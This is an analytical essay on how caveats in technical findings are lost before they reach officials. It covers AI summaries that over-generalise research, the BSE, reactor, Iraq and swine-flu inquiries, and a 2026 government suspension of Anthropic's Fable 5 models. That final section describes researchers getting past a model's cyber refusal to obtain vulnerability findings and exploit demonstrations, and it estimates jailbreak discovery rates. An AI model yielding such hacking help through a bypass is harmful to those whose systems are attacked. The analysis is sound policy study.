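The two comparisons are more compatible than they look. Offices rejected many suggested caveats and often wrote their own without prompting, so 40% of press releases in the groups with suggestions included a caveat, compared with 17% in the other groups. If a caveat in the press release raises the share of news stories with one from almost nothing to 20%, that 23-percentage-point gap would add four or five percentage points to the share of news stories with a caveat. The observed difference was five.

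Adams and colleagues measured headlines, main claims and caveats in the body separately, and found that caution survived best in the main claim. When a press release about an observational study had a cautious main claim, 64% of news stories did too. That figure somewhat overstates the effect of cautious wording, because 34% of stories had a cautious main claim even when the press release didn't. When the press release had an explicit caveat, only 20% of stories kept one. Headlines did slightly worse than main claims, perhaps because they are usually written by a sub-editor, who is a step further from the press release.

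Press offices can change their habits. Among offices that later took part in a trial, fewer than 10% of press releases about observational studies in 2014 and 2015 had a caveat about causation. During the trial, over 30% of their drafts had one before the researchers made any suggestions. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement after earlier research on health news. However, the offices in the trial had volunteered and may have cared more about accuracy than most.

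### Risks passed on by word of mouth

Officials also hear about findings in conversation, where nobody has the text in front of them. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how information about a risk passes through conversation, using 15 chains of about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

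The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each one along the chains. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them. Only 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all three distorted. Later speakers also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Losses were heaviest at the first two hand-offs, after which each remaining piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step.

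Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the third speaker made about 51% as many negative statements about triclosan as the first, but only 35% as many positive ones. By the tenth speaker, the figures were 24% and 11%. If the same happens with AI findings, a reassuring statement such as "with the safeguards on, it never succeeded" will disappear sooner than an alarming one such as "it broke into the network".

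But this may not be a general rule. The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics (an average of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1), and they tended to change the message to suit their own opinions. The study's computer simulations suggest that a group of like-minded people will eventually turn even a neutral message into a statement of what they already thought. In a ministry full of AI enthusiasts, the reassuring caveats might be the ones that get passed on.

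The experiment didn't track caveats as a separate category, but it found no significant difference in how fast different kinds of information disappeared. The test was also harsh, because the participants were members of the public who were paid a flat 15 euros and had no reason to get the details right, whereas a civil servant can take notes and look up the report.

### Summaries written by AI

A civil servant who is short of time may now ask an AI model to summarize a long report. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original abstracts or articles. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek, two versions of LLaMA and three of Claude.

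A summary can broaden a result by dropping the quantity or the group studied, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. The same kind of change would turn "completed an attack in 4 of 20 runs" into "completes network attacks".

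The next table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had a broad conclusion. The last column shows the results when the researchers also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusion, plain request | Broad conclusion, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
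| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy led every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write broader summaries. The reason is unclear, and the researchers tried only one wording. A request that names the details to keep might work better than a general warning against mistakes. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many ordinary chat windows don't offer that setting.

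None of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts, but this does not prove the summaries were faithful. When given a plain request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the share of broad conclusions from 20% to 40%, and its overall result narrowly missed significance.

For 100 full-length medical articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with expert-written ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones. (Odds make the gap look larger than frequencies do. A rise from 20% to 65% multiplies the odds by more than seven but the frequency by just over three.) The experts were specialists writing for other specialists. A generalist with an hour to write a briefing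 might do much worse, as the university press releases suggest, so the study doesn't show that AI would make a typical briefing less accurate.

Utrecht University's own announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, is a small example of the same problem. It reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether conclusions were broader than those in the original, without judging whether the evidence justified them. The 73% was also the result for one model with one prompt, and the sentence omits the model's name.

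Developers have since replaced all these models, and tests published in 2026 give mixed results. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for different audiences. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models' summaries. In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, ChatGPT captured the main points about as well as people did, though its errors tended to be worse. It was also more likely to describe a study's quality and context, where many caveats belong, but some of those descriptions were wrong. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries of a single medical consensus document and found no significant differences between the models' summaries and the experts'.

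*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. A civil servant who gives an AI tool only the evaluators' summary may therefore get a firmer claim than one who gives it the whole report.

A safety finding could lose more information if it passes through several AI systems before reaching an official. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people judged text more polished and credible after it had passed through a chain of AI systems, although its factual content had deteriorated. The official could then place more trust in a less informative version of the finding.

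A minister may also read a broad sentence more broadly than its author intended. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed one-sentence findings to 432 people and two AI models. Laypeople took unqualified claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to apply more widely than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them broader still. An evaluator might therefore approve "the model completes network attacks" as a fair short version without realising how broadly a minister will read it.

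Peters and Chin-Yee cite a proof of concept in which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, tested AI document summaries. A trial is weak evidence of how often civil servants use AI to brief ministers. That frequency matters because one AI summary early in the chain can affect every later version.

### The last text the evaluator controls

The percentages for health news don't apply directly to ministerial briefings. A civil servant doesn't need to attract readers, can telephone the evaluators, and may have to answer to the minister if her briefing proves wrong. But she may have only one page, and she knows what the minister hopes to hear. Governments rarely let researchers see briefings and their drafts, so it is hard to tell which of these influences is stronger.

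In either setting, the evaluators' own summary is usually the last text they control. If they put a caveat only in the body of the report, they rely on someone else to find it and decide that it matters. AISI's directors kept control for longer than most by writing to the Prime Minister themselves about Zero Energy. Evaluators can also leave the limits out of their own summary, as happened with a famous American reactor study in the 1970s.

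The press release trial suggests putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the main claim, as in "With its safeguards off and no defenders present, the new model completed an attack in 4 of 20 runs." This wording is awkward, but a civil servant would have to delete the conditions deliberately to remove them. If they were in the next paragraph, copying only the first sentence would leave them out.

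## What public inquiries found: BSE, Iraq, reactor safety and pandemic planning

In February 1989, four scientists advising the British government on BSE, a new cattle disease, concluded that it was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. In the next sentence they gave their most important caveat, that the implications would be "extremely serious" if they were wrong. Over the following seven years, ministers and officials kept repeating the main conclusion but largely forgot the caveat.

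We know this because a public inquiry later went through the government's files. Inquiries can often read briefings, drafts and private letters that researchers rarely see, and can ask ministers to explain them. They have examined some of the best-known cases in which officials lost the caveats attached to a technical finding.

### A remote risk from cattle

Government vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The four scientists who assessed the risk, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, had no direct evidence on whether people could catch it. Their best guide was scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which farmers had known for more than two centuries without any sign that it harmed people. They therefore judged that BSE was unlikely to infect people, but they could not be highly confident. They also warned that, because such diseases develop slowly, complete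 reassurance might take a decade or more.

The two sentences gave officials roughly the information the action threshold requires, that the probability was low and the possible loss very large. An official who remembers only the low probability has no reason to spend much on precautions.

The government did take one important precaution in June 1989, when it announced a ban on using cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal in human food. This went further than Southwood's advice to keep such offal out of baby food. But ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, after vets had found a similar disease in a cat, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new human brain disease, variant CJD, which has since killed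 178 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry, chaired by Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. It also found that people had cited the Southwood report's provisional opinion as scientific certainty and had lost sight of its warning.

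The missing caveat also affected enforcement of the offal ban. Slaughterhouse workers had to remove the banned offal, and inspectors had to check that they did. Both groups kept hearing that beef posed no danger, so they had little reason to think a scrap of spinal cord mattered, and enforcement was poor for years. When an official drops a caveat to calm the public, the people who carry out the policy may not hear it either.

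The scientists' report had faults too. It did not properly explain why adults could go on eating offal that was unsuitable for babies, when cattle with no symptoms might already be infected. It also used the word "remote" without giving a number, so the four scientists could have agreed on the word while meaning quite different probabilities, as Sherman Kent would have predicted.

### A summary that was not a summary

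Southwood's warning was left out of later accounts of his group's report. In the American reactor study, much of the distortion was in the report's own summary.

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972 to help Congress decide whether to extend a law limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The engineers, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke each possible accident into a chain of failures and multiplied their probabilities. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in a million years. But if 1 in 100 pipe breaks comes from an earthquake that also wrecks the cooling system, they coincide about once in 90,000 years, or 11 times as often. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and a calculation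 that misses one can produce a precise figure that is badly wrong.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually known as WASH-1400, had an executive summary written partly as questions and answers. One question was whether a nuclear plant could explode like an atom bomb. In its press release, the NRC claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Hendrie (1979), a later NRC chairman, quoted these figures when he sent Congress the commission's reassessment of the study. According to the abstract of *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979), people extensively quoted the summary as evidence that reactors were extremely safe.

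Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear power, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the Reactor Safety Study, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's general method as a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error ranges were too narrow. Some of its assumptions exaggerated the risk, partly because the engineers could not account for operators improvising during an accident. Others, such as its treatment of common cause failures, may have understated the risk.

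Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the executive summary, which they called by far the most widely read part of the report among the public and policymakers. They said it underemphasized the uncertainties and did not show the full consequences of an accident, which in the main report included delayed cancers, genetic defects and contaminated land as well as early deaths. Lewis told the commission that the document was not a summary of the report. According to Hendrie, Lewis considered it a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and thought it should not have been attached to the report.

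On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff had to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study, and could no longer give out the summary without the review. They could still use the study's numbers to compare reactor designs, since an error common to both designs matters less in a comparison. The commission also told staff to find out which past licensing decisions had relied on the study, an unusually thorough attempt to trace where a finding had been used without its caveats.

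A few days later, *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, said that the withdrawal had given opponents of nuclear power a psychological boost. The review's literal findings didn't help either side much, because a wider error range meant that reactors could be safer or more dangerous than estimated. But supporters had been relying on a precise low number, so losing it hurt them more.

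Readers of the summary may also have missed the main report's finding that small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal running and human error were important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant led to a small coolant leak, which the operators misunderstood and made worse, and part of the reactor core melted. A different summary might not have prevented the accident, but an official who had read only that reactors were very safe would not have known what to worry about.

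### Iraq's weapons

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior British officials and intelligence chiefs, told ministers in March 2002 that intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was "sporadic and patchy". On 9 September it said that intelligence "remains limited" and that much of its paper rested on judgement. It still judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Like Southwood's group, the committee reached a fairly clear conclusion from weak evidence, but unlike that group it thought the danger was probable.

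On 24 September the government published a dossier based on the JIC's assessments. The Prime Minister, Tony Blair, wrote in its foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He told the House of Commons that day that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons.

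A committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004. PBS (2004) reported its findings that the dossier may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, and that Blair's words to the Commons may have reinforced this. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Arms Control Association, 2004) reports that the committee also criticised officials for not making the limitations and caveats clear. According to The Independent, Butler said the dossier's lack of warnings known to the Joint Intelligence Committee was a "serious failing".

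The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The figure came from intelligence that probably referred to short-range battlefield munitions, but the dossier omitted this, and some newspapers reported that Britons were 45 minutes from attack. This is the same kind of omission as leaving "no defenders present" out of an AI finding. Butler's committee concluded that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared in that form.

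An article on openDemocracy points out that some of the dossier's statements would have been open to question even if the weapons had existed. That seems right. If a JIC member had privately put the chance at 80%, "beyond doubt" would have been wrong whatever soldiers later found in Iraq. An assessment can also include every caveat and still reach a false conclusion. Butler's committee found faults in the intelligence itself, including unreliable sources, which better wording in the dossier would not have corrected.

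The Iraq Inquiry similarly concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It had far more documents and witnesses than the earlier committee, but its confirmation was not entirely independent because its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, had sat on that committee. The committee's members are listed at the start of *Opening Statement by the Chairman* (Butler, 2004).

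### Planning for 750,000 deaths, or 65,000

British pandemic planners used a reasonable worst case in which half the population fell ill with influenza and 2.5% of those people died, or 750,000 deaths in a population of 60 million. A planning document published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) calls it "relatively unlikely" that both rates would be so high and warns that combining them can mislead. It still gives 750,000 as the advised figure for national planning. If the two rates were independent and each had a one in ten chance of being that high, the chance of both would be one in a hundred.

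When swine flu reached Britain in 2009, the government calculated a new worst case in which 30% of people would fall ill and up to 0.35% of those would die, or about 65,000 deaths. England's Chief Medical Officer announced the figure on 16 July and called it a reasonable worst case, but many headlines were alarming. At the time, the known death toll was between 10 and 60. The government reduced its worst case to 19,000 deaths in September and 1,000 in October.

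*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, the official review (Hine, 2010), recorded 457 known deaths by March 2010. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* concluded that the warnings of 65,000 deaths had "proved far too pessimistic". This treats the 65,000 figure as a forecast, but a mild outcome doesn't show that a severe one was implausible in July. A fairer criticism would be that the data available then did not support a fatality rate as high as 0.35%, even as an upper limit.

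Officials might also have been right to spend the money. Suppose £1.2 billion of preparations would halve the deaths in the worst case, saving 32,500 lives, and the government values each life saved at £1.5 million. The benefit is then about £49 billion, and the preparations are worthwhile if the worst case has a probability above about 2.5%. (These values are only illustrative. The real spending was on many different measures, and some would have saved lives in a milder pandemic too.)

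Hine, a former Chief Medical Officer for Wales, judged the response proportionate and effective overall. But she saw a tendency to assume the worst case when information is lacking and to fund the response accordingly. The alternative is to plan for the most likely outcome, watch closely and change course if necessary. She said ministers should choose consciously between the two approaches, but didn't say which is better. She also found that ministers and officials expected too much of early modelling, which could not be reliable with so little data, though it became extremely accurate later when the data improved.

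Officials found it hard to scale back plans they had built around a severe pandemic. Several people told Hine that containment measures, such as tracing contacts and giving them preventive drugs, stayed in place longer than was useful. By then, the outbreak was plainly milder than feared, so a clearer explanation of "reasonable worst case" would probably not have solved this problem.

A worst case can also make a government look better prepared than it is. Under guidance in another document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, local planners were to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 deaths, and to expect national help if the toll approached 750,000. Someone who saw only the national figure might have assumed that every area had prepared on that scale. Hine objected to a national plan that implied readiness for many thousands more deaths than services could handle, and recommended that ministers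 decide how many deaths to plan for.

The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario and had concentrated on coping with its effects, giving too little thought to preventing its spread. The scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, as the planning document stated. Ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged the advice they got. The inquiry recommended assessing a range of scenarios instead of a single worst case.

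The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, described the response to Covid-19 as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as a lost month. It cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. In 2009 officials needed to avoid treating a severe scenario as a forecast, but in early 2020 it was just as dangerous to keep treating one as a remote possibility after the evidence had made it likely. Worst-case scenarios should therefore be presented with a probability that someone is responsible for revising.

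### Which part of the finding disappeared

A missing caveat doesn't always exaggerate the danger. The direction depends on what the caveat was about.

| Case | What the public heard | What was missing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | The risk to people is remote | How serious a mistake would be | Reassurance |
| Reactors | Fatal accidents are extremely rare | The wide error range and the delayed harm | Reassurance |
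| Iraq | Iraq has these weapons | The weakness of the intelligence | Alarm |
| Swine flu | 65,000 people could die | How likely that was | Alarm |

Officials dealing with BSE remembered that the probability was low but forgot how large the loss could be, so the danger seemed smaller. Nearly the opposite happened with swine flu, when the public heard how large the loss could be but not how likely it was, and the danger seemed larger.

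In the reactor and Iraq cases, most of the caveats left out of the summaries concerned confidence in the findings. Omitting such caveats makes a claim sound firmer whether it is reassuring or alarming, so reactors seemed more certainly safe and Iraq more certainly dangerous. A rule such as "when in doubt, assume the summary exaggerates the threat" would have helped a reader of the Iraq dossier but misled a reader of the reactor summary.

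These cases also don't consistently match the pattern in Moussaïd and colleagues' conversation chains, where frightening information lasted longest. With BSE, the reassuring statement lasted, in a ministry responsible for both the beef industry and food safety. Moussaïd and colleagues also suggested that groups keep whatever suits their existing opinions. This fits BSE better, though four famous cases are not enough to confirm it.

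### Did officials know what they were leaving out?

Officials may have fully understood the limits of the findings but left them out to calm people or win an argument. This explanation is worth taking seriously, especially for Iraq.

The people who drafted the dossier knew the caveats, because the JIC had written them and its chairman, John Scarlett, was in charge of the drafting. So the omission can't be explained by caveats getting lost as the findings passed from one reader to the next. But according to the Acronym Institute's summary, the Butler committee found no deliberate distortion by politicians and treated the blame as collective.

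The evidence suggests that many of those involved believed the main claim. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, records that the inquiry asked Sir Richard Dearlove, who headed the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) when the dossier was written, whether he had worried about caveats disappearing. He replied that he was happy with what the dossier said, given what they believed at the time. His answer is self-serving but plausible. Someone who is sure of a conclusion can easily see a caveat about the evidence as a technicality.

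Political pressure could also have had an effect without anyone noticing. The historian Peter Hennessy recounts in an essay published by the British Academy that Lord Hutton, a judge who had investigated the death of a government weapons expert, thought Scarlett might have been "subconsciously influenced" by suggestions from the Prime Minister's press staff. Scarlett knew the limits of the intelligence, gave them too little weight, and was helping to write a document meant to persuade. If he was subconsciously influenced, neither "he misunderstood" nor "he misled" describes his actions very well.

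It is harder to say what Blair understood. He had received the JIC's assessments with their caveats, but he could have written "beyond doubt" because he misread the caveats, because he discounted them, or because he was making the best case for a policy he had already settled on. The Iraq Inquiry thought the JIC should have told him that its intelligence did not establish the claim beyond doubt. If it had told him and he had kept the words, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation.

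Officials' private actions can be better evidence than their speeches of whether they understood a warning, because those who missed it won't act on it, while those who are hiding it may. The offal ban suggests that at least some people in the government understood that Southwood's group might be wrong about BSE, so their public silence on that possibility was partly a choice. But the inquiry's evidence that they thought the risk remote is also convincing. They sensibly took a precaution against something they didn't expect to happen, but told the public only that they didn't expect it.

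The test is inconclusive for Iraq. British troops went to war with protective suits against chemical weapons, which shows that commanders took the threat seriously but not how likely they thought it was. They would have done the same if they had thought the chance was 10%.

In the reactor case, the researchers could hardly have misunderstood their own calculations. Lewis's remark that the summary was really a public statement suggests a decision to reassure the public. But his group called the study itself a conscientious and honest effort, and the researchers had also underestimated the uncertainty in the main report. They may have left it out of the summary partly because they didn't realise how large it was.

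The clearest sign that ministers simply misunderstood advice comes from Hine's pandemic review, although that case caused the least scandal. Hine found that ministers expected too much of early modelling, which concerns what they believed rather than what they told the public. She therefore recommended training ministers in the strengths and limits of scientific advice. She interviewed almost 100 people, including those who gave and received the advice. Some of the advisers may have been glad to blame ministers' expectations, but the criticism is more credible because the review was otherwise full of praise.

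The rival explanation accounts well for omissions from public documents, whose writers usually knew about the caveat and had an audience to persuade. It explains less well what officials believed. In most of these cases, they seem to have chosen to omit a caveat they already thought unimportant. Repeating it to them would not have changed much unless someone also explained how it could reverse the decision.

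### The cases nobody investigates

Inquiries are better at establishing who received which document and what it said than what anyone understood by it. They can compare an assessment with the speech based on it and find the draft in which a sentence disappeared. But a minister's initials on a briefing show only that it reached her desk, and her testimony comes years later, when everyone knows how things turned out. Hine wrote that she had a responsibility to use hindsight sparingly, which is hard to do.

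A bigger problem is that governments usually set up inquiries after a disaster or a scandal. If an official reads a report properly, keeps its caveats and makes a sensible decision, there is normally nothing to investigate. Needless caution may also go unexamined, because the people who would have benefited from getting a delayed product sooner often don't know it.

Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions based on technical findings and 20 end in disaster. Inquiries examine all 20 and find that a caveat had been lost in 12 of them. Whether this is strong evidence that losing caveats causes disasters depends on how often caveats were also lost in the other 980 decisions.

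| Decisions with a missing caveat, out of 1,000 | Disasters when a caveat was missing | Disasters when the caveats survived |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 of 600 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| 100 | 12 of 100 (12%) | 8 of 900 (0.9%) |

In the first row, losing a caveat makes no difference to the chance of disaster, while in the second, disaster is over 13 times as likely when a caveat is missing. The 20 inquiry reports would be identical in both cases, so we could not tell from them which row describes the real world, however carefully their chairmen worked.

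The remedies that inquiries recommend are also hard to evaluate. After the Butler Review, the JIC began describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence in a box on the front page of each assessment (see *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*). This seems like a good idea, and it resembles current rules on separating likelihood from confidence. But nobody who looks only at later failures can tell how often the box prevents a misreading.

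The swine flu review is a partial exception. Hine says the government set it up in line with common practice, and she concluded that the response had been highly satisfactory. She still found that ministers had mistaken expectations and that some measures had continued too long, which suggests that officials can misunderstand technical advice even when no disaster exposes the mistake. Governments could learn much more by picking technical findings at random each year, including ones that led to uneventful, successful decisions, and comparing what the evaluators wrote with what the minister was told.

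## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its newest models three days after their release. Officials acted after Amazon told them its researchers had found a way past some of the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the finding was minor and called the order a misunderstanding. If that is right, officials shut down a product used around the world because they misread a technical report. The inquiries into BSE and Iraq could check such claims against government files, but the public evidence here consists of a few letters, some testimony to Congress, statements from both sides and a lot of anonymous briefing.

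### From release to restoration

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with new safeguards, including automated filters that passed most requests about hacking to an older model. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted, and only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said the company had told the government several times that the release was coming and that the government did not object.

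Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

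Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about a jailbreak that nobody had yet called a national security matter.

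At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable was unavailable to users by about 10 p.m. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented, so officials had no established procedure to follow.

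On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### What Amazon's report showed

Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. In her Luta Security post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. They got past one of Fable 5's refusals, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested repairs to the code.

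Others described the result very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis written three days after the order, sets out both sides' claims and calls the facts murky. It quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who publicly made the administration's case.

| Who described it | What the bypass produced |
|---|---|
| People familiar with the matter, to Axios | Access to parts of Mythos that pose a national security threat |
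| Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein | The "operability of a cyber weapon" |
| Anthropic on 12 June | A few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known |
| Moussouris | Scripts that test repairs |
| Anthropic on 30 June | Several vulnerabilities and, in one case, code demonstrating how to exploit one |

The first two descriptions don't necessarily contradict the others. Code that demonstrates a flaw can help a defender confirm a repair, but also help an attacker. Security workers call such code a proof of concept. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon was mainly concerned about the model's ability to write one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, mentions the vulnerabilities but omits the demonstration, the part of the finding that reportedly worried Amazon most.

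Eighteen days later, Anthropic described the demonstration in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also produce the demonstration, and the eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If so, anyone who used the bypass to get these results gained nothing they couldn't have got from other models.

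Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this answer, which omits how many attempts each model needed. Still, outsiders could easily check the claim if they had the report, so inventing it would be risky.

A more serious limit is that the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A test easy enough for every model to pass can't show how much better the best one is, even if its results are accurate. The officials needed to know whether the same bypass would work on a hard task that only a Mythos-level model could do. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose" any such capability. This describes what happened in the report, and it is a weaker claim than saying the technique could not have done so.

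Moussouris had read the report and thought the order was far out of proportion to it. In her view, the model was doing ordinary defensive work, which no developer could block without making the model worse for defenders. She is well qualified to judge: she helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report security flaws, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which Moussouris says that Anthropic isn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she had argued for years that defensive work should be exempt from export controls, so her view of this order was fairly predictable.

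One detail in her account also helps the government's case. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. An official could agree with her about everything in the report and still give that risk more weight.

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The number of signatures is weak evidence about the finding, because Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report. But the signers were well placed to describe what defenders lost when the models went offline, and officials had to weigh that loss.

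### "No universal jailbreak"

Anthropic said in a statement on the night of the order that no tester had found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of trying. Nobody has shown this claim to be false, but it is partial.

The launch post three days earlier said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but also that Britain's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first test. The later statement names the institute among the testers but omits this progress. An official who read only the later statement would have found the institute's work simply reassuring.

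If a success is equally likely in every hour, then by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one are compatible with a true rate as high as about one discovery every 333 hours. At that rate, a hundred skilled attackers who each spent ten hours a week on the problem would find about three universal jailbreaks a week. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and Anthropic also monitors the model's use to catch people who try. But the institute's progress is a reason to doubt that the true rate is close to zero.

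It is also unclear how bad a jailbreak could be without counting as universal. A footnote in the launch post defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent. A technique that defeated most, but not all, of the protection against hacking requests might fall outside that definition. The statement of 12 June defines the term more loosely, as a method that bypasses the safeguards "very broadly".

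Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a narrow jailbreak, so saying that there was no universal one didn't address it. But the same statement also says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually, so a patient reader could have worked out most of the caveat.

The administration also made an incomplete claim. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that the jailbreak had bypassed the barrier between Fable's ordinary users and Mythos's full hacking abilities. The safeguards are indeed the main difference between the two products, which share the same underlying model. But his description leaves out how much of Mythos's ability the jailbreak exposed, and most listeners will assume it exposed all of it.

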